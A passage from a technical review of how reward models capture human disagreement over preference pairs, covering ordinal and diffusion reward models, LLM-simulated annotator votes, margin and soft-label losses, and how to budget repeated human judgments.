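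If a developer collects only one judgment per pair, it therefore makes sense to ask how strong the preference is and to allow ties. These extra answers take little effort to give and provide information about scale that a binary choice does not. But they do not remove the ambiguity of single labels. The graded judgments in the last column of the table above could come from a population divided on every pair or from one unanimous on each, and the learned spread would be the same. That spread combines differences between people with differences between pairs that the model does not capture.

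A more promising use of these models is to train one on a few thousand pairs with repeated labels, then use it to find divisive pairs in a much larger single-label dataset. Zhang and colleagues argue that training such a model costs less than collecting several annotations for every pair. The results would depend on how similar the two datasets are, and with an AUROC of around 0.6, many of the pairs flagged as divisive would be false alarms.

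### Ordinal ratings

Newer models use more flexible distributions but have been tested less against human disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that rates each response from 1 to 9. The distribution over ratings is given by the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits as its next word. Training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is strictly higher than one drawn for the rejected response.

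The training data are about 130,000 pairs from public datasets, each with a chosen and a rejected response. An optional second stage labels responses good, normal or bad, which shifts their probability towards ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. For general data, an AI model assigned these labels and people made simple corrections.

The researchers say that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators. It can, but the loss can also widen the distribution when annotators agree. Two identical responses must have the same distribution. Because the loss gives no credit for ties, it is lowest for such a pair when that distribution is uniform over all nine ratings, which minimizes the chance of a tie. The loss would be infinite if the model put all of its probability on a 5, even if everyone agreed that both responses deserve a 5. A wide distribution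 may therefore mean only that the response was in close comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues' categorical form avoids this by counting a tie as half a win.

Their main experiments measured accuracy, calibration and the ability to separate good responses from bad ones. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with the ordinal loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model improved benchmark accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Calibration error on RewardBench fell from 26.7% for the untrained model to 10.6%, and to 5.2% with the quality labels. This test compared predictions with a single quality level for each response, verified by GPT-4o and people. None of the tests compared the predicted distribution with several people's ratings of the same response.

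### Diffusion reward models

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) adapt diffusion, a technique best known from image generation. Their model starts with a random number and removes noise from it in ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. This produces one sampled reward, and repeating the process 32 times produces a distribution, which can have any shape.

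The researchers trained two versions. One learned from 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. During training, the researchers added noise to a rating and the model learned to predict the noise. If similar responses received ratings of both 1 and 4, the model should learn to produce samples near both values.

The other version learned from 273,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. These pairs have no ratings, so the team invented them, giving each chosen response +0.5 and each rejected one −0.5. They also added a Bradley-Terry loss to encourage the model to score the chosen response higher. The invented ratings make the distribution hard to interpret. If annotators choose a certain kind of response 55% of the time, the ratings alone would teach the model to put 55% of its samples near +0.5 and 45% near −0.5. The two peaks would appear whether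 people had strong opposing preferences or hardly cared.

Only the version trained on ratings was tested against repeated human ratings. Wang, He and colleagues compared its samples with the scores that several annotators gave each response in HelpSteer2. The main baseline ignored the response and always predicted the overall distribution of scores. The table gives three measures of the distance between the predicted and human distributions, and lower is better for each.

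| Attribute | Prediction | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | L1 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Overall distribution of scores | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Overall distribution of scores | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the predicted scores, on average, to match the human ones. On a five-point scale, the diffusion model was off by about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.0 for the baseline. The other two measures depend on how much probability the distributions share at each score, and by these the model was better than the baseline on helpfulness and worse on correctness. The model has learned something about individual responses, but only a modest amount about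 how human scores for the same response vary.

The team also found that the samples fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness scores differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose scores differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high scores. Separate clusters were more common when scores differed more, but false alarms were frequent. About 43% of responses had helpfulness scores that differed by two or more. If that figure applies to the responses in this test, 53% of the responses whose samples formed separate clusters would have such a difference.

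When choosing the best of several responses, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average reward improved results slightly, by 0.06 to 0.38 points. This kind of check compares the chosen response with a designated answer, so it does not show whether the spread of the distribution matches how much people disagree.

### Ensembles that match the share

Halpern and colleagues fit a set of reward functions to match preference shares, instead of giving each response its own distribution. This keeps the connection between one person's opinions of different responses, which independent draws lose. A set of 100 functions can exactly match the shares of 63%, 63% and 56% that neither Bradley-Terry nor the mean-variance form could fit, if 56 functions rank the responses A > B > C, 30 rank them C > B > A, 7 B > C > A, and 7 C > A > B.

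The method avoids the problem of scale, because only the order of the rewards within each function matters. But it trains on preference shares, which require repeated labels. The check against human disagreement also needs them, because it compares the fraction of functions favouring a response with the fraction of annotators who chose it. With one label per pair, every target would be 0 or 1. A single reward function that ranked every chosen response above the rejected one would match those targets perfectly, so adding a second would not improve the fit.

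## Simulating the missing annotators with language models

A developer with a dataset of single labels could in principle ask more people to judge every pair. Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses contain about 170,000 pairs, so collecting ten judgments per pair would take 1.7 million. Padmakumar and colleagues regard several human judgments per pair as the gold standard. Because of the cost, they instead use a language model to generate the extra judgments, which they call a silver version.

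Even rough votes from a language model could indicate how much people disagree about a pair, which a single human label leaves out. If the model's votes split on the necklace pair and agree on the arithmetic pair, a developer can tell the two apart without recruiting more annotators. This only helps if the votes divide roughly as people's would.

### Getting votes from a language model

The simplest method is to send a language model the same pair many times, with some randomness in its output, and count its votes. This measures the model's probability of choosing each answer. If that probability is 0.70 for the short necklace answer, ten votes estimate it with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

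Developers with access to a model's token probabilities can read the model's estimated preference directly from them, which avoids sampling error. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes this method using Google's PaLM 2-L. The prompt showed two responses and ended by asking which was preferable. The researchers then compared the probabilities of "(1)" and "(2)" as the next word. Because language models tend to favour a response based on its position, the researchers repeated the prompt with the order reversed and averaged the two results. If the short answer gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the estimate is 0.70.

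A third option is to ask the model for a percentage. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists stated scores, repeated votes and token probabilities as ways to obtain a soft label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* compares stated distributions with sampled ones, and some of its prompts ask the model to consider reasons people might disagree, such as cultural differences or ambiguous wording. An advantage of asking for a percentage is that the prompt can specify the population, whereas a token probability may reflect only the model's doubt about which response is better.

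Developers can also have the model vote as different people, as Li and colleagues did with their seven personas. The result then depends on which personas they choose and how often each one votes. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) addresses this by generating a broad set of simulated people, then combining a few of them to represent a target survey's population. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) avoids role-play and asks models directly for statistics about a group, citing several studies in which personas gave mixed or poor results.

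Finally, the votes can come from several different models. This adds less information than the number of votes suggests, because the models make some of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.174 between the errors of different language models used as judges. If every two votes have correlation ρ, then n votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.174, ten judges are worth about four independent judges, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than six. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, gives a practical example. A majority vote of eight language models predicted people's choices less accurately than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

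Repeated votes from one model are a more extreme case, since every vote has the same bias. More votes give a better estimate of what that model would choose, but they don't bring that estimate closer to what people would choose.

### Turning ten votes into a margin

Padmakumar and colleagues made an early case for simulation in December 2024. They sampled ten votes on each training pair from Llama-3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their prompt defined "the better answer" as the factually correct one for questions and a helpful, harmless one for conversations. They did not mention personas or ask the model how other people would choose, so all the variation among the ten votes came from sampling.

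The sampling setting probably made the votes more unanimous than the model's probabilities implied. Padmakumar and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely words needed to reach 90% of the probability. If the model gives one answer a probability of 92%, all ten votes will go to that answer.

They converted the votes into a margin term, a number subtracted from the reward gap in the training loss. With v votes for the first response out of n, the margin is

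m = |v − n/2| / (n/2)

Ten votes to none give a margin of 1, eight to two give 0.6, and five to five give 0. The loss is then

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where the chosen response is still the one in the original dataset. A pair with a margin of 1 needs a reward gap of 1.4 to reach the loss that an evenly split pair reaches at 0.4.

Meta had used human ratings of preference strength in the same way for Llama 2. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had already tried this with ratings from GPT-4, which graded each pair on a similar four-step scale. The GPT-4 ratings raised accuracy on Anthropic's test comparisons from 60.8% to 61.7%. Padmakumar and colleagues were more interested in whether a margin would make predictions follow the share of people who prefer each response.

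The researchers trained a reward model based on DeBERTa-V3, a small language model, on four datasets with simulated margins. They compared it with a popular reward model of the same type that the Open Assistant project had trained on the same data without margins. The test set had 150 pairs, 25 from each of the four training datasets and two others. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged their estimates. The annotators also judged whether each prompt had a single correct answer or several good ones.

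The table gives the correlation between the annotators' estimates and each model's predictions.

| Test pairs | Number | Without margin | With margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts with several good answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Prompts with one correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| All in-domain pairs | 100 | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| WebGPT | 25 | 0.677 | 0.637 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 25 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
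| OpenAI's summaries | 25 | 0.468 | 0.585 |
| InstructGPT-J | 25 | 0.573 | 0.544 |
| All out-of-domain pairs | 50 | 0.377 | 0.488 |
| PRISM | 25 | 0.472 | 0.658 |
| UltraFeedback | 25 | 0.248 | 0.277 |

The margin helped on prompts with several good answers and did almost no harm on prompts with only one. The average error in the predicted share also fell, from 26.3 to 23.4 points on prompts with several good answers and from 26.5 to 23.8 points on out-of-domain pairs.

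These samples are small, however. A correlation of 0.572 from 106 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.69, and the interval for a correlation of 0.377 from 50 pairs is about 0.11 to 0.59. Both improved figures lie well inside these intervals. Because the two models scored the same pairs, the difference between them is probably more certain than these intervals suggest, but Padmakumar and colleagues report no interval for it. Results for individual datasets are even less reliable. On WebGPT, the correlation fell while the average error improved.

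It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the simulated votes. Padmakumar and colleagues trained the margin model themselves and selected the best of several learning rates, but compared it with an already released model. A second model trained the same way with every margin set to zero would have been a better comparison.

The test also relies on three people's guesses about what others would choose. Padmakumar and colleagues argue that asking annotators for these guesses is more reliable than asking for their own preferences. This is plausible here, because three votes could only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. But if all three annotators misjudge how many people like long answers, a model that makes the same mistake will score better.

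### How the margin treats disagreement

Padmakumar and colleagues describe the margin as a form of regularization, but it does not restrain the reward model when the simulated votes split evenly. The margin is then zero, and the loss is the ordinary −log σ(g), where g is the reward gap in favour of the response the human chose. The model is still trained on the pair's hard label, and minimising the loss on that pair alone would push g towards infinity.

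The margin m only gives less contested pairs more influence on training. This influence is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap g grows, σ(m − g). At a gap of zero, the rate is 0.50 for evenly split votes and 0.73 for unanimous ones. The ratio of the unanimous rate to the split rate rises with the gap but never exceeds about 2.7.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, strong simulated evidence against a human label makes training favour that label more. Suppose the human annotator picks the short necklace answer and all ten simulated votes favour the long one. The margin is 1, the same as if all ten had agreed with the human, so training pushes harder towards the short answer than if the votes had split evenly. Dropping the absolute value and counting votes for the chosen response would fix this. The margin would then be −1, and the pull at a gap of zero would fall to 0.27.

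A soft label handles these cases differently. If q is the simulated share preferring the short answer and g is the reward gap in its favour, the loss is

−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g)

This loss is lowest when the predicted share equals q, as is the log loss averaged over a whole population, so the best gap g is ln(q / (1 − q)). The pull on g is q − σ(g), and a negative pull moves g in favour of the long answer. The table compares the two losses when the human annotator chose the short answer.

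| Simulated votes, short to long | Margin | Pull at zero gap, margin loss | Pull at zero gap, soft label | Best gap, soft label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | Infinite |
| 8 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −1.39 |
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.50 | Minus infinity |

With the margin loss, the best gap is infinite in every row.

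One might hope that pooling would correct this, since human labels on similar pairs point in both directions. It does so only in part. Suppose 80% of people prefer the short answer on each of many similar pairs, and the simulated votes correctly split eight to two on all of them. The average margin loss is

−0.8 log σ(g − 0.6) − 0.2 log σ(−g − 0.6)

which is lowest at a gap of 1.81, a predicted share of 86%. If the true share is 90% and the margin is 0.8, the prediction is 95%. Without a margin, the same labels would have given the right answer in both cases. Simulated votes can therefore make the predicted shares worse even if they are perfectly accurate. The order of the pairs doesn't change, though, so a margin could still improve a correlation like the ones in Padmakumar and colleagues' test.

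### Training on simulated soft labels

Unanimous votes are a practical problem for soft labels because the best gap is infinite. A common solution is to add an imaginary vote to each side, which turns ten to none into eleven to one and gives a gap of 2.4.

Developers whose software only accepts hard labels can draw a single vote for each pair at the start of every training pass. If q is 0.80, the label is "short" in about four passes out of five. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this gives the same expected loss as training on the soft label. Drawing again on each pass matters because a model that sees the same draw every time can memorise it. On the CIFAR-10H photographs, this method worked better than soft labels when each photograph had only a few annotations, and equally well when it had all of them.

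*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports a more direct test with simulated preferences. The researchers first relabelled popular preference datasets with PaLM 2-L, but most of the soft labels were between 0.95 and 1, almost the same as hard labels. They therefore created new pairs with more closely matched responses. One of the new datasets contains plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film.

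They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward gap is a constant β times the amount by which training has raised the log odds of writing one response instead of the other. The researchers compared three losses:

- the ordinary DPO loss, with the simulated majority as a hard label
- the soft-label loss
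- a "geometric" loss, which multiplies the reward gap by 2q − 1, so that evenly split pairs have no effect

Of the models tested, the soft-label model predicted preferences between plans most accurately on average. The ordinary DPO model was 94.0% accurate on pairs like those in its training data, but its accuracy fell to 61.6% on plans from GPT-4 and 66.3% on plans from GPT-3.5.

The soft-label model wrote worse plans, however. Its plans beat GPT-4's 35.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for ordinary DPO and 72.4% for the geometric loss. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to match preference shares stays close to its training data, where mediocre responses may be common. If the model always writes its most probable response, that response may be mediocre. Exaggerating the gaps between responses makes estimated shares less accurate, but it can help a model produce the better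 response.

PaLM 2-L supplied the training labels and also judged the plans, so these win rates partly measure how well each model learned PaLM 2-L's preferences. The geometric loss also doesn't estimate a share, because for any pair with q above 0.5 it keeps falling as the gap grows, just like the hard-label loss. A developer who wants both accurate shares and good text could train a separate reward model on soft labels and then decide how strongly to optimise the language model against it.

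### Combining a human label with simulated votes

Training only on simulated shares discards each pair's one human judgment. A Bayesian update can keep it by treating the simulated share as a prior and the human label as new evidence.

Suppose the simulated share is q and we treat it as equivalent to k earlier human votes, of which kq were for the short answer. Let y be 1 if the actual annotator chose the short answer and 0 if not. The combined estimate is

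(kq + y) / (k + 1)

This is the exact Bayesian average if the true shares of pairs with simulated share q follow a beta distribution with mean q. The variance of that distribution, V, is the average squared error of the simulated share, and it determines k:

V = q(1 − q) / (k + 1), so k = q(1 − q) / V − 1

Suppose the ten simulated votes on the necklace pair split eight to two for the short answer, and the simulated share is typically off by 20 points, so V is 0.04. Then k is 3, and the ten simulated votes count as much as three human ones. The combined estimate of the share who prefer the short answer is 85% if the annotator chose it and 60% if they chose the long one. With a typical error of 10 points, k would be 15 and the human label would hardly matter. With a typical error of 30 points, k would be 0.8, so one person's choice would outweigh the ten simulated votes.

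The number of simulated votes doesn't appear in the formula. Simulating a thousand votes instead of ten would reduce the sampling error in q, but k would still be low if the language model predicts people's preferences poorly.

Single human labels are not enough to determine the right value of k, because they don't measure how widely the true shares vary among pairs with the same simulated share. Measuring that variation requires a second human label on some of the pairs. We can then estimate V by averaging (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q), the product that Lee and Barber use, over those pairs.

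The formula suits an isolated pair, but when there are many similar pairs, using it to set soft labels gives the simulated votes too much influence. If the simulated share is 80% on all of the 1,000 gift questions for which 55% of people prefer the short answer, the average target with k = 3 is (3 × 0.80 + 0.55) / 4, or about 74%. Pooling the human labels would give about 55%. Adding more questions doesn't reduce the error, because the simulated share is wrong in the same way on each one.

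The formula fails here because it assumes that the simulation's errors on different pairs are independent. A language model that overrates brevity will do so on many pairs, and human labels on those pairs can correct it. One solution is to train the reward model first on simulated soft labels and then on the human labels, so the simulation is only a starting point. The human labels would then largely determine predictions for pairs that resemble many others, while predictions for unusual pairs would stay closer to the simulated shares. None of the studies discussed here has tested this for preference shares.

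### Weighting pairs by confidence

More recent work often uses simulated judgments to decide how much each pair should count in training. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, first train a small model on 30% of a dataset's human labels. The small model then labels the other 70% of pairs, and a larger language model learns from its labels. If the small model predicts that a share q of people would prefer its favourite in a pair, the pair gets the weight

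2q − 1

This weight equals Padmakumar and colleagues' margin, so a share of 80% gives 0.6 in both cases. But a weight of zero removes an evenly split pair from training, whereas the model still trains on the pair's hard label when the margin is zero.

The table compares this method with ordinary DPO on all of the human labels. The score is the percentage of prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained model's response higher than the starting model's.

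| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, harmless | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Anthropic, combined | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The weighted method won seven of eight comparisons, although its human labels covered only 30% of the pairs. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

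This result is surprising because the small models matched the human label on only 63% to 69% of Anthropic's pairs. Pooling may explain it. A model trained on thousands of single labels averages out some of the differences between annotators, so its choice may be closer to the majority's than one person's is. If so, the method works because it discards minority views. When 60% of people prefer the short answer on many similar pairs, the small model labels every pair "short" with a weight of 0.2, and no label represents the other 40%. Afzali and colleagues wanted better responses and did not test whether the larger model's preferences matched the share of people who preferred each response.

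*SP^2DPO* (2026) uses language models to set β, normally a constant in DPO, separately for each pair. With a larger β, a smaller change in the model being trained produces a given reward gap. The original preference labels don't change, so a contested pair can have a weaker effect on training but still has a winner and a loser.

### Matching score gaps

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, give each pair a finite target for its reward gap. A large language model, the teacher, scores both responses, and the reward model learns to reproduce the difference. The loss is

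(reward gap − score gap)²

If the teacher scores the two necklace answers 8 and 6, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 2 and rises when the gap is larger. A margin would only push the gap above 2.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on responses to up to 10,000 prompts, with the teacher providing all the judgments. The table shows its average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
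| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Matching the score gap | 72.7% | 75.7% |

With both teachers, matching the score gap improved accuracy on RewardBench more than using a margin did. But that accuracy doesn't show whether the gaps correspond to preference shares. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 implies that 88% of people prefer the first response, but a teacher's scores out of ten need not follow that scale. To estimate shares with this loss, a developer could replace the score gap with the log odds of a simulated share.

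### Filtering out disagreement

Developers can also use simulated judgments to decide which pairs to keep. Afzali and colleagues trained on only the 30% or 40% of pairs their small model was most confident about. In all six of their comparisons, this did worse than weighting, and the best cutoff differed between datasets. Filtering by confidence also removes the pairs most likely to be contested, which is a further disadvantage when estimating shares.

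In a second set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues used pairs that already had preference labels and kept a pair only if the teacher chose the same response as the original label. This filter can remove mistakes, but it also removes genuine minority preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer the short answer on a group of similar pairs, and the teacher always picks the short one. The filter discards every label in favour of the long answer, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs will predict that everyone prefers the short one.

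## Collecting repeated human judgments on a limited budget

All the methods described so far need some pairs that several people have judged, either to tell a divided population from a mixture of unanimous verdicts or to check how reliable simulated votes are. The open question is how many pairs and how many people this requires.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair its annotators judged. At those prices, giving every pair in Anthropic's public dataset ten labels would take 1.7 million judgments and cost between $170,000 and $1.2 million. Most university groups could not afford that, but a large AI company could. However, the Skywork team employed fewer than 20 annotators over about nine months, and so few people are a poor sample of any large population.

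### Whose votes the datasets contain

Two larger datasets followed MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended NVIDIA's series to science, programming and 13 languages besides English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which annotators choose their favourite of four responses.

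| Dataset | Size | People per item | Annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | About 200 English speakers |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | About 1,000, all in the United States |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 | Over 6,400, from 77 countries and regions |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 3,603, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

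Zhang and colleagues report 189 annotators for MultiPref, while *ResponseRank* (2025) reports 227. Some papers list PersonalLLM among datasets with several votes per pair, but Halpern and colleagues note that its votes come from reward models.

None of these panels is a random sample of the public. In MultiPref, two of the four votes on each pair come from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field, so the average weights experts and crowdworkers equally. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the population changes with the topic, since people with software engineering experience judged the code and fluent speakers judged each language. They also followed guidelines, such as checking whether code had enough comments, so their votes measure quality as the guidelines define it, which may differ from what users would choose. Community Alignment comes closest to a general population, with a subset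 of 2,215 annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

Survey researchers correct unbalanced samples by reweighting them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) applies this to language model evaluation, recruiting people by demographic group and adjusting the results to match census data. Suppose 60% of annotators are under 35, compared with 30% of the population, and the short necklace answer is preferred by 70% of younger people and 40% of older people. The raw share preferring it is 58%, and reweighting lowers that to 49%. This works for averages over many pairs, but a panel of four may have no one over 35 to reweight.

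The number of annotators also limits precision, however many pairs each one judges. If 55% of people have a stable preference for brevity, a random sample of 20 people estimates that share with a standard error of 11 percentage points. The standard error falls to 3.6 points with 189 people and 1.6 points with 1,000.

### Votes that never reach the dataset

A developer can pay for repeated judgments and still discard the disagreement among them. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the HelpSteer2 annotators compare the two responses directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0 for a tie. As with HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, they kept only the three votes closest to each other for each pair, and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart. They also excluded the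 22% whose average rounded to 0.

After these steps, no pair remains on which the three retained votes disagree about which response is better. Votes for opposite responses can lie within two points of each other only if they are all −1 or 1, and then their average rounds to 0, so the pair is removed. The filters raised Cohen's kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, but they did so by removing every visible disagreement about which response is better. HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same procedure, but its release keeps the pairs that average 0.

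Quality control can exclude all of an annotator's work, not just individual votes. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues discarded the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Some of these annotators were probably careless, but people with unusual tastes would also consistently disagree with others. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues suggest instead monitoring whether annotators agree with their own earlier judgments. This is fairer to people with minority preferences, but it can still penalize honest annotators who change their minds.

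HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores, but NVIDIA later released each annotator's judgments. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that developers should do this. Releasing the judgments costs almost nothing once they have been collected, and without them nobody can estimate the share of annotators who prefer each response from the data.

### How rough a share from a few votes is

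With m independent votes on a pair, the observed share has a standard error of √(p*(1 − p*)/m), which the table gives in percentage points.

| Votes per pair | Standard error at 50/50 | Standard error at 90/10 | Chance that a 50/50 pair looks unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 29 | 17 | 25% |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 13% |
| 10 | 16 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | Almost none |

Three votes give only a rough estimate of a pair's preference distribution. If the population split 70/30 on every pair, 37% of three-person panels would still be unanimous, and the observed shares would have a standard deviation of 26 points even though the true shares did not vary. A developer can correct the variance of the observed shares across a whole dataset by subtracting the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1), where p̂ is a pair's observed share and m is its number of votes, but no correction can recover the true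 share for an individual pair.

Combining votes with a model's prediction helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Small panels are most useful where the model's predictions are least accurate. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% for a group of pairs and is typically off by 10 points. Under the beta distribution from the Bayesian update for simulated votes, adding four human votes to a pair lowers the typical error only to 9 points. If the model is typically off by 20 points, four votes lower the error to 14.

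Estimating preference shares precisely requires many judgments of the same responses. Before collecting their dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, recruited by the polling company YouGov in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four responses to each, which gives about 5,000 choices per prompt and a standard error below 1 percentage point. The survey measures opinion on those 60 prompts very well, but the same 300,000 choices could have covered 300,000 different pairs.

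### New pairs or repeated ones

For training a pooled model, labelling new pairs is usually better than relabelling old ones. Li and colleagues found this when they compared 50,000 pairs labelled once with 5,000 labelled ten times. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few repeatedly if examples are cheap, annotations are expensive and worker quality is above a threshold.

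The first two conditions carry over easily to preference shares. Suppose creating a pair costs g, each judgment costs c, and the developer wants to estimate the average share of a group of similar pairs. The most efficient number of judgments per pair is

m = √( (g/c) × E[p*(1 − p*)] / Var(p*) )

where a result below 1 means one judgment per pair. If the average share is 0.70 and its variance is 0.04, one judgment is best when pairs cost almost nothing, two when a pair costs as much as a judgment, and six or seven when it costs ten times as much. Since language models write the responses, most chat data are at the cheap end. A prompt that a medical specialist spent half an hour writing is not.

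The condition about worker quality is harder to apply to preferences. In the research on noisy labels, each example has a correct answer, and repeated labels help to find it. If annotators are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. When preferences split 60/40, a majority vote hides the minority's preference rather than correcting an error. Repeated judgments from different people also don't remove the effect of carelessness, because random labels pull the average towards 50% however many votes there are.

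The best allocation can also change with the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares weak labels costing $0.10 with high-quality labels costing $1 on five question-answering tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above that. These amounts are specific to those tasks, which have correct answers, but something similar should hold for preferences. Once a reward model has learned what it can from the text, more single labels add little, and the remaining error comes from differences between pairs that the model doesn't distinguish.

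Repeated judgments of the same pairs are a better use of the budget than judgments of new pairs when the developer needs to know what share of people prefer each response in particular pairs, such as responses to a fixed set of contested political questions. They are also better when the aim is to measure how much disagreement the model doesn't explain.

### Second labels on a random subset

A developer can use different designs within one dataset. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes spreading a fixed number of annotations unevenly, so that some examples have several labels and others have one or none.

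Suppose a developer can afford 100,000 judgments. They use 5,000 on 2,500 randomly chosen pairs, each judged by two people, and keep those pairs out of training. The other 95,000 go to new pairs. Losing 5% of the training labels raises the standard error of a pooled estimate by less than 3%. The developer can use the held-out pairs to measure the model's average squared error in the share. As Lee and Barber do, they multiply the two labels' deviations from the prediction for each pair, then average the products. When the predictions are close to the true shares, the standard error of this average is at most about 0.005, which is small enough to detect a typical error of 10 points (a squared error of 0.01).

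The same 5,000 judgments could instead provide ten labels on each of 500 pairs. If the model is about equally accurate on all pairs, this is three times as precise, because ten votes allow 45 comparisons between votes. It also shows more of the shape of the distribution than two labels per pair can. But 500 pairs could easily miss a rare kind of prompt on which people are sharply divided. A sensible compromise is to collect second labels on a couple of thousand pairs and larger panels on a few hundred.

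The subset of pairs that gets a second label has to be random. If annotators refer the pairs they find difficult to a second annotator, the second labels will overstate disagreement in the rest of the data. It also helps if the same annotators judge many of the same pairs, because their choices then show which preferences tend to occur together. HelpSteer2 is weak for this purpose because any two of its 1,000 annotators rarely judged the same items. Community Alignment is better, with a median of 26 conversations per annotator and many prompts shared between annotators.

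### Giving people something to disagree about

Collecting more votes cannot reveal a preference for a response that nobody was offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, the votes do not measure this difference.

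They tested 21 language models on the prompts from their survey, using GPT-4o to classify the responses by the values they expressed. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the proportion of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% across models, and the proportion with a response emphasising security from 30% to 53%.

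Community Alignment uses this method, which makes it good for learning what people disagree about. But people will split more often over responses written to differ than over two typical chatbot answers, so the rate of disagreement in such a dataset is not a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use. A smaller complication is that someone who picks one response out of four has not said which of the other three they prefer, so estimating what share of people prefer one response to another requires further assumptions.

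### Graded answers and ties

A developer can ask each person for a more detailed judgment instead of asking more people. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1 and use it as a soft label. On a five-step scale, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, and so on down to 0. The method keeps judgments that developers often discard. According to the paper, Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3 but trained only on the two strongest, which it treated as equal.

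Their method rests on one assumption, that the average grade for a pair equals its preference share:

E[Z | pair] = p*

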